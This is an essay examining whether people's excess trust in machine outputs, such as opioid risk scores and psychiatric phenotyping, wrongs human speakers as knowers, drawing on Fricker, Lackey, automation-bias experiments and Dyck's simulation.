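# Credibility excess toward AI systems as a form of epistemic injustice

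## Fricker's account and the argument about machines

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower, a person who can find things out and tell others about them. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of her book on the subject, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) described how prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker less than he should. Most later work starts from this form of epistemic injustice. Several philosophers have since argued that people can suffer a related wrong when the listener believes a machine too much.

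Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, discusses such a case. Kathryn, a patient in the United States, was in acute pain and said she had never misused drugs. An automated system had scored her at high risk of opioid misuse. Her doctor relied on the score, and in July 2020 the hospital sent her home while she was still unwell.

What Kathryn told her doctor is testimony in the philosophers' sense, which covers any case of one person telling another that something is so. Her doctor had to decide how much credibility to give it. Credibility here means how likely a hearer thinks a source is to be right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that judging a human speaker's credibility involves judging both her competence on the matter and her sincerity. A patient may be wrong about herself, or she may be lying to get a prescription.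 A risk score can be wrong but cannot lie, so the doctor has to judge only its competence.

A source receives a credibility excess when a hearer gives it more credibility than the evidence about it supports, and a credibility deficit when the hearer gives it less. Kathryn's case looks like both, since her doctor seems to have believed the score too much and her too little, but whether it is depends on how accurate the score was and what other evidence the doctor had. Pozzi grants that a doctor with valid reasons to distrust a patient may disregard what she says.

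### Power, prejudice and the disbelieved speaker

Fricker begins by defining social power as a socially situated capacity to control what other people do. A traffic warden has this power over drivers when she writes a ticket, and also when they park carefully because she might write one. Social power can also work through the structure of a society, without any particular person exercising it. Fricker counts it as power, for example, when members of some group hardly ever vote, although nobody in particular keeps them away.

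Identity power is power that depends on shared ideas about social groups, such as what women, gentlemen or tradesmen are like. It can operate even if nobody involved accepts those ideas. A woman may know that a stereotype about women is false and still be silenced by it.

Fricker's example comes from Anthony Minghella's screenplay for *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects, correctly, that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf. She has good evidence, because Ripley has Dickie's rings and Dickie had told her he would never take them off. Dickie's father replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Fricker grants that he means well and may not notice that he is using Marge's sex to silence her, but she thinks he still exercises identity power over Marge.

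Hearers need stereotypes because they have to judge speakers quickly and often know little about them. Some stereotypes are reliable, such as the assumption that a family doctor knows some medicine. A stereotype causes problems when it carries an identity prejudice, which is a prejudice against people as members of a social group. The Internet Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with Solomon, a character Fricker borrows from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in a small rural community believing that women are poor abstract thinkers, and he encounters no evidence against this there. At that stage he is mistaken but not irrational. He then goes to university and studies alongside very capable women. If he still holds the belief after that, something other than evidence is sustaining it, which Fricker identifies as an ethically bad feeling about the group.

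Her main example of the effects of such prejudice is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, Tom Robinson, a young black man, is accused of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since boyhood. When the prosecutor asks why he used to do Mayella's chores for nothing, Robinson says he felt sorry for her. The white jurors think a black man who pities a white girl is claiming to be superior to her, so his honest answer destroys whatever trust they had begun to feel, and they convict him.

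Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely believe Robinson is guilty. This is why Finch ends his speech by begging them, under his breath, to believe Robinson. Prejudice has affected their judgment, so they fail to learn something true and wrong Robinson in the same act.

Fricker draws her definition of testimonial injustice from cases like this. She defines it generally as a credibility deficit that a speaker suffers because of the hearer's prejudice. In the central case, this is an identity prejudice that follows a person through work, school, courts and politics, as racial prejudice follows Robinson. Fricker also includes cases where the prejudice is more limited. For example, referees at a science journal may have a dogmatic dislike of a certain research method and mark down everyone who uses it. This testimonial injustice may badly damage the researchers' careers, but Fricker calls it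 incidental because the dislike does not expose them to other kinds of injustice, such as legal, economic or political ones.

On Fricker's account, a credibility deficit, however large, is not a testimonial injustice unless it involves prejudice. Suppose an ethicist looks up a man on the web, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. When he criticises a theory in her field, she discounts his opinion. In fact he is also an ethicist, employed in a medical department. She has given him less credibility than he deserves because of an honest mistake. Fricker adds that there would still be no testimonial injustice if the search had been hopelessly careless. The ethicist would be to blame for sloppy thinking, but she would not have insulted him as a knower. The prejudice condition is demanding, and any attempt to apply the theory to machines will have to meet it or argue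 that it is unnecessary.

### Why Fricker excludes credibility excess

All these cases rest on Fricker's rule that a hearer must match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is offering the truth. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) calls this rule the *evidentialist norm of credibility* and also measures a deficit against the evidence. Fricker first defines excess and deficit slightly differently, by comparing the credibility a speaker receives with what he would have received if the hearer had not been prejudiced. The two measures give the same answer for Marge and Robinson but may not for a machine, since a doctor can overrate a risk score without any prejudice about social groups. In that case, only the comparison with the evidence still works.

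The matching rule forbids giving a speaker too much credibility as well as too little, so someone who believes a speaker too readily, for example because of his upper-class accent, breaks it just as Greenleaf does. Even so, Fricker denies that a single case of excess is ever a testimonial injustice.

Fricker rejects the natural complaint that the man with the accent has more than his fair share of credibility. She argues that the idea of fair shares applies to goods like wealth and health care, which are limited and which people compete for, so it is hard to decide how to divide them. With credibility, she says, the evidence already determines how much each speaker should get. She adds that credibility is not generally finite, so a hearer who gives one speaker too much does not run short for the next, though several critics dispute this.

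These two points are separate, and one could be true without the other. Suppose that in some dispute a hearer could believe one side only by disbelieving the other. Credibility would then be scarce in that dispute, but the evidence would still determine how much each side ought to get. Fricker calls Robinson's trial a zero-sum contest between the word of a black man and that of a white girl, which is in tension with the idea that there is enough credibility for everyone. Her wording allows for such a case, though, since she says only that credibility is not *generally* finite.

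Fricker's other consideration matters more for her theory. Testimonial injustice is supposed to wrong a person as a knower, and credibility excess does not insult or belittle the person who receives it, though it can cause them trouble. Fricker imagines an overworked family doctor whose patients have nobody else to ask and keep bringing him questions that call for a specialist. He cannot correct their assumption that he knows the answers without damaging their confidence in him, and he worries that his best guess may mislead them about something serious. She also imagines a professor who needs hard criticism of a draft before a conference and shows the draft to a junior colleague who admires her too much to criticize it. Both would be better off if people believed them less, but neither has been disrespected as a knower, and if anything they get too much esteem.

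Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, defend the same distinction between being worse off and being wronged as a knower, but they use a case in which the person wronged is better off. She may receive useful help from someone who offers it only because he wrongly thinks she is incapable of managing alone, and he still underrates her as a knower. Like Fricker, they therefore treat epistemic injustice as a matter of discrimination, separate from the distribution of goods.

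Fricker allows one exception. She imagines a boy from a ruling elite whose schooling, accent and confident manner lead almost everyone to defer to him for years. He will probably benefit greatly, but he may also become so arrogant that he can no longer take criticism or change his mind. In that case, Fricker suggests, other people have quite literally made a fool of him. She thinks the answer to whether he has been wronged as a knower is "probably Yes". But no single act of deference wrongs him enough to count, and the injury comes only from their accumulation. She treats it as a special, cumulative form of testimonial injustice and leaves her definition unchanged.

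In her 1998 paper, *Rational Authority and Social Power*, Fricker wrote as if credibility excess and deficit were both epistemic injustices. She says in a note to the 2007 chapter that the considerations above changed her mind. She therefore excluded excess deliberately, and it is fair to ask how widely her reasons apply.

Fricker's arguments mainly concern the person whom others believe too much. The family doctor, the professor and the boy from the elite all receive excess credibility, and in each case Fricker asks whether the excess wrongs the person who receives it. Only her remark that credibility is not finite bears on anyone else, because it implies that one speaker's surplus takes nothing away from other speakers.

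### The argument in three steps

Fricker's best reason for excluding credibility excess is that it does not insult its recipient. This reason has little effect on the argument about machines, which concerns harm to a third person whose word the hearer sets aside in favour of the machine's output. In Kathryn's case, the worry is that her doctor wronged her by trusting the risk score over what she said.

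In an early version of this argument, Symons and Alvarado argue that machine learning, statistical modelling and similar techniques can wrongly lower a person's standing as a knower or as a source of testimony, largely because the people affected cannot see how the systems work or get errors corrected. A prisoner may be unable to contest an automated parole decision, and a borrower may never find out why a lender turned her down. They think this can happen to anyone in a subordinate position, including university faculty. They focus on credibility deficit, while Pozzi explicitly discusses excess in *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?*, a short companion to her article on Kathryn. She warns that automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence against it, may lead doctors to credit a score over a patient "without good epistemic reasons".

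Psychiatry supplies a second example, though it is still mostly prospective. Slack and Barclay (2023), in *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, consider software that infers a person's mental state from data from her phone or wearable device. The software might treat a phone that keeps running out of charge as a sign of depression, while the patient says she is not depressed. Her denial carries unusually little weight in psychiatry, because clinicians have often read disagreement as another symptom of the illness. Slack and Barclay do not claim that the patient should always win such a dispute.

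Put generally, the argument has three steps:

1. People give machine outputs more credibility than the evidence supports.
2. When machine and person disagree, this excess costs the person.
3. That cost is an epistemic injustice.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. The first fails wherever people trust a machine only as far as its record warrants, which takes some arithmetic to work out. Slack and Barclay cite a study by Philip Henson and colleagues, who followed 63 people with schizophrenia and 27 controls through their smartphones for three to six months. Their method had a sensitivity of 89% for relapse (the share of real relapses it caught) and a specificity of 75% (the share of non-relapses it did not flag). Suppose 10 in every 100 patients are heading for a relapse. The software would flag about 9 of them, along with 22 or 23 of the other 90, so only about 28% of its warnings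 would be right. If 50 in every 100 were heading for a relapse, about 78% would be right. In the first setting, a psychiatrist gives a warning a large credibility excess by treating it as near proof, but not by taking it as a reason to ask the patient how she is. If she replies that she has hardly left the house because she broke her leg, that is also evidence, and it should lower the estimated probability that the warning is right.

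The second step, from the excess to a loss for the speaker, can fail even where the excess is real. A doctor may think far too highly of a risk score and still believe the patient, because an X-ray shows the broken bone. Or the score may happen to support what the patient says, so that the doctor's exaggerated faith in it benefits the patient. To justify the step, one has to explain how the excess causes the loss.

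As for the third step, a machine may cause a real and harmful loss of credibility that is not unjust. Symons and Alvarado themselves say that not all epistemic harms are unjust. On Fricker's account the deficit has to come from prejudice, and a doctor who overrates a score but has nothing against the patient seems much like the ethicist with the careless web search.

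## Whether people give machines too much credibility

The first step of the argument is that people give machine outputs more credibility than the evidence supports. To show this, a researcher has to know how good the machine is, or at least what its users had reason to believe about it. Showing that people trust machines a great deal, or more than they trust humans, is not enough, because a very accurate machine deserves a lot of trust, and one that outperforms doctors deserves more trust than doctors do.

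In medical diagnosis, ranking the machine above the person is sometimes correct. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of a set of cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. A group of experienced physicians solved 19.9%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, but they were at a disadvantage because they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues.

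Someone who knows these figures, and nothing else about a case of this sort, should believe the system over a physician working under those conditions. But treating the system's answer as certain would still be a credibility excess, because even at its best the system got 15% of the cases wrong.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Most of the evidence for credibility excess comes from research on automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the user follows a wrong output despite other information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system has not prompted them. For example, a pilot on autopilot commits an error of omission if he misses a drift in altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter reading plainly differs from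 the flight plan. Either error counts as automation bias only if someone with the user's training could find the contrary evidence with reasonable effort. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing contradicts it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

Researchers found that pilots gave automated systems too much credibility long before modern AI. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. In 2017, Lyell and colleagues gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system. In simple scenarios, wrong advice increased errors of omission by 33.3% and commission by 65.8% compared with no advice.

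There are two main explanations for automation bias. One is that people take a mental shortcut, letting an automated prompt stand in for a proper search to save effort. The other is that people overtrust the system, thinking it is more capable than it is. In 2002, Dzindolet and colleagues found some support for the overtrust explanation. After learning why an automated aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

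The difference matters here because someone taking a shortcut may have no opinion about how reliable the system is. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore distinguish weak automation bias, in which a user follows an output without checking it, from strong automation bias, in which she follows it despite having seen evidence against it. They count the medical students' errors as weak bias because the students looked up less of the information that could have verified the advice.

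Weak bias is poor evidence of a credibility excess. A student who skips the check may be tired or in a hurry, and might say, if asked, that the software is often wrong. Strong bias looks more like a judgment of credibility, since the user has both the output and the contrary evidence and sides with the output. Even then, she may have other motives. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because it lowered their own professional risk.

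Chatbots may make weak bias more common. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) point out that a search engine leaves its user to compare several documents, while a chatbot gives one fluent answer and makes the comparison optional. Their argument is theoretical, and they report no experiment. They also argue that language models produce plausible text without tracking whether it is true. That would be a reason for caution, but how much credibility an answer deserves still depends on how often answers of that kind are right.

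### What pathologists did with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, judged the same 20 while seeing a working AI system's estimates. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and made sizeable errors on many of the others. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because one kind of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells.

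Of the 560 estimates that the experts made with AI, 67 moved across the 25% threshold to agree with the system. The change corrected the expert's error in 29 cases and introduced an error in the other 38, about 7% of all the estimates.

By this count the system did slightly more harm than good, but the experts' average error fell. Without a time limit, it went from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the AI. With ten seconds per image, it went from 15.3 to 12.2. Both results are possible because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still cross to the wrong side of the line. If the true figure is 26%, going from 30% to 24% cuts the error in half but turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The 38 lost judgments were mostly more serious than that, since the experts' final estimates in those cases were off by nearly 24 points on average.

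Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 as strong automation bias because the experts abandoned their own correct judgments. The design does not quite support this. The experts had made those judgments two weeks earlier, and they may not have had a contrary estimate in mind when they looked at the image with the system's figure beside it. There was also no second round without AI. Pathologists often disagree with one another on this task and may well disagree with their own estimates from two weeks before, so some of the 38 might have changed from correct to incorrect anyway.

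In another respect, 7% understates the chance that an expert gives up a correct judgment when the system is wrong, because the 560 estimates include many where the system was right or the expert was already wrong. Still, Rosbach and colleagues were struck by how seldom the experts accepted advice that contradicted their first judgment, whether or not the advice was right.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, returned to the same data to see how far the experts had moved towards the system's figure. A common measure of this is the weight of advice:

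weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight is 0 if an expert ignores the system's advice and 1 if they adopt it. An expert who first says 40%, then sees the system's 20% and settles on 30% has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. The researchers also modelled the final estimates as a weighted average of the experts' earlier estimates, with a weight of 0.55, and the system's, with a weight of 0.44. Under time pressure the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

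Whether a weight of 0.44 is too much depends on how the system compares with the expert. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice, so the experts gave the system more weight than human advisers tend to get. But moving halfway can be rational if the adviser is independent and about as accurate as oneself, and in this experiment some experts consistently beat the system while others did worse. An average near one half is therefore not evidence of excess. The experts also moved towards the system's figure, though less strongly, when it was further from the truth than their own. That made their estimates worse, but they could not see the true figure, so it was hard for them to tell when to discount the advice.

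The difficulty of the decision may matter too. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* (2024) also compared accuracy with and without AI. Participants relied on the AI appropriately when a decision took little mental effort, but too much when it took a lot.

### Following an AI against one's own prediction

In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) controlled what participants knew about the AI, so they did not need to know how accurate it was. Participants played a game for money in which one player decides whether to trust a stranger with her stake. If she hands it over, it triples, and the stranger then either keeps everything or returns half. In one round, the player received advice based on the stranger's past choices, labelled as coming from either a human expert or an AI. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil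 and Grützner, 2023) describes an early version of the study.

Some players judged from the stranger's record that he was very unlikely to cooperate. Jovchevski and colleagues report that only 6% of these players cooperated with him without advice, but 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Expert advice had no significant effect.

Schreck and colleagues count this sort of behaviour as overtrust because players received the advice only once and so had no experience to suggest it was better than their own judgment. Advice is still evidence, and software might be good at reading a record of past choices, but it would have to be extremely good to justify following it here. With the payoffs in the 2023 description, a player who hands over 1 gets back 1.5 if the stranger cooperates and nothing if he does not, so she should expect to gain only if she thinks the chance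 of cooperation is above two thirds. If she started at 10%, the advice could bring her to two thirds only if she thought it 18 times as likely to appear when the stranger was going to cooperate as when he was not. Players had little reason to think that about an AI they had just encountered. Some may have wanted an excuse to be generous, but an expert's advice should have served just as well.

This is better evidence of a credibility excess than the pathology experiment, although it measures whether people followed advice, not how accurate their beliefs were. Klingbeil and colleagues also found that overreliance often led to worse outcomes for the players and undesired effects on third parties. The experiment was a game between strangers, however, and a doctor treating a patient may behave differently.

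### When people trust machines too little

Other research finds the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people discount an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than human judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey documented this in 2015 among people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues accept these findings and conclude that people can trust machines too much or too little.

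Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, gave people written justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some by humans and some by language models. Participants guessed who had written each one and said whether they agreed with it. They showed no overall preference for the human texts and favoured the machine texts in especially difficult moral scenarios. However, they agreed less with texts they *believed* a machine had written, whoever the actual author was. This belief may have lowered their agreement, or they may have guessed that a machine wrote a text because they disagreed with it. Because the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, it cannot show that readers gave AI less credibility than it deserved.

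In a repeated trust game reported in *AI与人谁更可信?* ("Which is more trustworthy, AI or humans?"), participants played 20 rounds with each of six partners, some labelled human and some AI. A program made the partners return money 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, with the same odds for both labels. At first participants invested equally in humans and AI. Over time they invested more with the AI partners and were less likely to stop after a loss. The odds did not justify this difference, but participants may have trusted the humans too little rather than the AI too much.

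Small changes in wording may account for some of the conflict. Schreck and colleagues cite work by Hou and Jung showing that changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm can produce opposite results. The first step of the argument therefore can't be assumed to hold in general. It holds in some situations, and anyone who relies on it has to show that it holds in the one they are discussing.

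### When deferring is reasonable

A user who gives up a correct judgment for an AI system's wrong output may still have acted sensibly. A reviewer raised this objection with Jovchevski and colleagues, arguing that if an expert is unsure of her own estimate and the system has served her well before, following it seems rational rather than biased.

An example shows how strong the objection is. Suppose a radiologist is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree 34 times, and the system will be right in 27 of these and the radiologist in 7. If she always defers, she will abandon a correct judgment in 7% of cases, the same rate that Rosbach and colleagues found. Deferring is still her best policy unless she can tell which 7 cases those are. The pathologists' record looks worse because they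 lost 38 correct answers and gained only 29, while the radiologist loses 7 and gains 27.

Jovchevski and colleagues give two replies. One is that a user's confidence in herself is irrelevant, because trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. That seems right. They add that researchers can detect miscalibration by checking whether the resulting decisions were correct. But this does not work for single decisions, because even perfectly calibrated trust will sometimes lead to a wrong answer, as the radiologist's 7 lost cases show.

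Their other reply, an example about a loan officer, is better. The officer is assessing a small business whose income varies in an unusual but legitimate way. He thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy, though he is not confident, and an AI system labels the applicant high-risk. He knows that the system's data contain too few people who earn their living from gig work, but he defers to it because it has generally been accurate. His low confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to trust the system less in this case. The example shows that deference under low confidence can be excessive, but not that it usually is. Without the officer's knowledge of the data, his decision would look reasonable.

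The original pathology study did not account for confidence, but Rosbach and colleagues later did. Experts who had been more confident when working alone relied less on the system, as the objection predicts. The effect was small, however. Going from "not at all confident" to "completely confident" reduced reliance by about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how a user should treat an AI system that is more reliable than she is. On the view he calls AI preemptionism, she should replace her own reasons with the system's output. The main support for this view is the track-record argument that if a source reliably outperforms a user, mixing in her own opinion will only make her less accurate. Lange objects that the output may not reflect everything the user knows, and that the system's general success can hide this from her. A doctor who drops her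 own reasoning in favour of an opaque output may also end up with no reasons at all. He thinks users should weigh the output as one more reason alongside their own.

The radiologist's case supports him. When she disagrees with the system, the chance that it is right is 27 in 34, or about 79%, down from 90%. She should still follow it, but with less confidence. But if she has evidence about a particular image of a kind that makes her right 95% of the time, and the system disagrees with her, it is right only about a third of the time, and she should trust herself.

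In practice Lange would have users defer by default, with four exceptions. A user should hold back if the question lies outside the field in which the system has been shown to be reliable, if there are signs of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or if she has evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account. This is closer to preemptionism than his definitions suggest, since a user defers whenever none of the exceptions applies. But the exceptions help in judging whether a particular act of deference was excessive. They depend on what the user knew at the time, as Fricker's rule of matching credibility to the evidence requires, and not on how things turned out. The loan officer knew about the gap in the data, so he should have held back even if the applicant later defaulted.

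### Proposed remedies

Jovchevski and colleagues want to reduce overtrust by making outputs slightly harder to accept. One of their tools is the reflection machine, which Haselager and colleagues described for medicine in 2024. It shows the user questions, such as why the system might have made this recommendation or what is unusual about this patient. The other is the defeater, a built-in signal that an output may be wrong, which comes from Veluwenkamp and Buijsman. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind the output, while a rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different answer. For example, if a system diagnoses condition A from a scan, a rebutting defeater might display laboratory values that fit condition B better.

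Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters because they bring out the contrary evidence. This should help with weak bias, where the user has not looked at that evidence. It less obviously helps with strong bias, which by definition persists after the user has looked, though it might work if she takes a warning more seriously when it comes from the system she trusts. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge practical problems: reflection takes time that some users do not have, too many warnings can overload them, and people may learn to click through the questions without thinking.

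They did not test either tool, and the evidence on related measures is mixed. Vered and colleagues found in 2023 that explaining an output did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them accept more. Explanations also had no significant effect in *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*. But Skitka and colleagues found that holding people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced errors of both omission and commission. The closest support for reflection machines probably comes from Buçinca and colleagues, who found in 2021 that overreliance can fall when a system's design forces people to think before they accept its advice.

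A proper test would have to count the good advice that people reject as well as the bad advice they accept. If the pathologists had kept their first estimates, they would have preserved the 38 correct judgments but also the 29 wrong ones, and their average error would have been larger.

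## How believing a machine can cost a human speaker

The second step of the argument is that a machine's excess credibility leads to a loss for the speaker. Fricker's disputed remark that credibility is not generally finite challenges this step. If she is right, a doctor can overrate a risk score without believing his patient any less.

### Whether one speaker's excess is another's loss

*Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice* (Dyck, 2025) reports that the philosopher David Coady calls Fricker's remark "clearly wrong" because giving everyone maximal credibility all the time would be irrational and psychologically impossible. This shows that there is a limit to how much credibility a hearer can give, but not that believing one speaker more means believing another less. A hearer who moderately trusts ten people can come to trust one of them more without trusting the other nine less.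 Coady also claims that credibility is often in short supply and that speakers often compete for it. The argument about machines depends on this second claim, which may be true of some disputes and false of others.

In *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice*, Medina (2011) treats credibility excess as an undeserved privilege. He agrees with Fricker that credibility is not a scarce good, but he thinks hearers judge it by comparison, so ranking some speakers higher means ranking others lower. Picinali (2025), in *Epistemic Injustice in the Criminal Trial*, finds two arguments in Medina's text and suspects him of conflating them. One is that excess is unjust because it makes credibility disproportionate to merit, even if nobody receives less than they should. The other is that believing one person too much may well involve believing someone else too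 little. Only the second would show that a patient loses credibility with her doctor when the doctor believes a machine too much.

Picinali works out when that second argument holds. An excess for one claim forces a deficit for the other if the two claims exclude each other and together cover every possibility. In a criminal trial they do, because the defendant is either guilty or innocent, so any excess probability given to one side has to come from the other. But suppose a historian hears one survivor blame a war on state X and another blame it on state Y. The evidence supports a probability of 0.5 for the first account and 0.2 for the second, which leaves 0.3 for other explanations, such as a third state or an accident. If the historian overrates the first account at 0.6, the extra 0.1 can come entirely from those other explanations, leaving the second account at 0.2.

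A person and a machine can disagree about a question with only two possible answers, such as whether a patient is depressed, or one with many, such as which illness she has. Kathryn's case is more unusual because her high risk score and her denial that she misuses drugs could both be correct. They conflict only if a doctor treats the score as a finding that she does.

Scarcity can also come from outside the dispute. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, point out that users of online platforms compete for limited attention, so an unearned credibility excess for dominant users can directly cause a deficit for marginalised ones. In their case, though, the excess goes to people an algorithm has ranked highly, not to the algorithm itself.

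### Lackey's scientists and expert witnesses

Jennifer Lackey argues in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* that a hearer can follow Fricker's rule of matching each speaker's credibility to the evidence and still commit a testimonial injustice. She imagines male scientists who give their female colleagues the high credibility they are due. The men are sexist, however, and always consider themselves even more reliable, so they never accept anything the women report. The same can happen if the men overrate one another instead of themselves. Lackey says that when other people receive excess credibility, a fair assessment may be "functionally equivalent" to a deficit.

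She thinks credibility becomes scarce when somebody must be lying, as when a woman reports a rape and the man says they had consensual sex on several occasions. Not every disagreement has this effect. If two people disagree about whether a restaurant is open, one has probably made an innocent mistake, and a hearer can go on thinking well of both.

This distinction works against the patient when it is applied to a risk score. A doctor who believes her over the system can treat the score as one of the system's expected errors and trust the system as much as before. But if he believes the score, he more or less has to conclude that she is lying, since people generally know whether they have misused drugs. A patient who denies being depressed is in a better position, because her doctor can think she is sincere but mistaken.

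Lackey's "expert excess" is probably the closest human parallel to an overrated machine. In American prosecutions for shaken baby syndrome, doctors testified that only shaking could cause the combination of bleeding beneath the membranes around the brain, bleeding in the retina and brain swelling. In 1996 a court convicted Audrey Edmunds, a carer, on this basis and sentenced her to eighteen years, although she maintained her innocence and nobody had seen her shake the baby. From 2001, research showed that infections and other illnesses could produce the same three symptoms. Lackey thinks the juries gave the experts an excess of credibility because no amount of defence evidence could outweigh their testimony.

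It is less clear that the jurors in 1996 believed the experts more than the evidence they had supported. They had heard doctors say that shaking was the only possible cause, and if that had been true, character witnesses should not have counted for much. Lackey also suggests that an equally reliable witness without the title of expert would almost certainly have led to different verdicts. If so, the title itself added credibility, but she offers no test of this. Researchers can test this for machines by giving people the same advice under different labels, as Klingbeil and colleagues did in their trust game.

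Lackey says that judgments about persons have to be fair in relation to one another, while judgments about things like coffee cups and computers only have to fit the evidence. This seems to count against extending her view to machines, but her example compares two things, and nobody is wronged if she overrates her computer and judges her coffee cup correctly. When a patient disagrees with a computer, the comparison is between a person and a thing, and the patient can lose something if her doctor overrates the computer.

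### Dyck's simulation

Dyck grants that credibility may never be scarce, but argues that a more basic good, confident belief in what is true, often is. He uses a computer simulation to show that credibility excess within one group can affect who gains that belief and when.

The model adapts one that Kevin Zollman published in 2007. A community of agents, for example medical researchers, has to choose between two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is in fact slightly better, but the agents know only that it is either better or worse than A by a fixed amount. Each agent starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better, and the simulation then runs in rounds:

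1. Each agent uses the treatment she currently thinks better, a set number of times.
2. She reports her successes and failures to everyone.
3. Everyone updates their confidence in B by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

Only trials of B teach the agents anything new. If they all give up on B after a run of bad luck, they will never find out that they were wrong. By Dyck's definition, the community reaches correct consensus when every agent is more than 99% confident that B is better.

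He adds the possibility that agents misreport. Each agent has a reliability of 0.85, meaning she reports an outcome correctly 85% of the time. He divides the agents into a dominant and a marginalised group, and members of the dominant group treat reports from their group, including their own reports, as having a reliability between 0.85 and 1. All other judgments of reliability are correct, so nobody in the model suffers a credibility deficit.

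Suppose B works either 60% or 40% of the time. Agents with a reliability of 0.85 will report success in 57% of trials in the first case and 43% in the second. A hearer who knows this gives each reported success odds of 57 to 43 in favor of the higher rate, while a hearer who assumes the reports are always correct uses 60 to 40. If both start at 50% and hear five more successes than failures, the first becomes about 80% confident that B works 60% of the time, and the second about 88%. A hearer who overrates a source overreacts to its reports, whether they favor B or count against it.

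Dyck ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with communities of 12, 24 or 48 agents. As the dominant group's excess grew, correct consensus became rarer, because a few unlucky reports could make overreacting agents give up on B permanently. Communities that did reach correct consensus took fewer rounds on average. Both effects were stronger when the dominant group was larger. The loss of accuracy affected the whole community, but the dominant group got most of the gain in speed. Its members reached 99% confidence sooner as the excess grew, while the marginalised agents' times showed no clear trend. In successful runs, the dominant agents also had slightly higher confidence in B on average.

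Dyck concludes that the excess involves an epistemic injustice, but the advantage he identifies is narrower than that may suggest. His comparisons of speed and confidence cover only runs that ended well. When the early reports were misleading, the same overreaction made dominant agents quicker to abandon the better treatment. The dominant group also made up at least half of every community he simulated, and he says its advantage might shrink or vanish if the group were small.

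The model concerns human groups and would need several changes to apply to machines. It would have to include the machine as a source with its own reliability, possibly well above 0.85, and some or all of the people would have to overrate it. If a single system advised everyone, its errors would no longer average out as those of many separate reporters do. The people who overrate the machine, perhaps doctors, would take the place of the dominant group and make up their minds sooner than patients who judged it correctly. If everyone overrated it equally, that gap would disappear, as Dyck says of his own groups, but people might still settle on the wrong answer more often. The simulation would also have to measure how far a patient's reports still changed anyone's mind, because a patient in Kathryn's position loses out as a speaker, whereas Dyck's marginalised agents lose out as learners.

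### When only one recommendation can win

*When Trust is Zero Sum* (Malone, Afroogh and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of scarcity directly to AI. It defines trust as an attitude that credits someone with competence and truthfulness and promotes reliance on them, and it calls trust a rivalrous good, one that people compete for. If a doctor recommends one treatment and a program recommends an incompatible one, the patient can follow only one of them. The paper acknowledges that trust is not always rivalrous, since people often trust several advisers about the same decision and can sometimes combine conflicting advice or hedge between two options.

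Malone and colleagues' main example has two patients choosing among a male doctor, a female doctor and an AI system, all of them trustworthy enough, so at least one will go unused. Studies have found that patients rate female doctors less favourably than male ones, so patients might rank the AI between the two. The AI would then replace the woman but not the man. The paper presents this as a possibility and does not report that it has happened.

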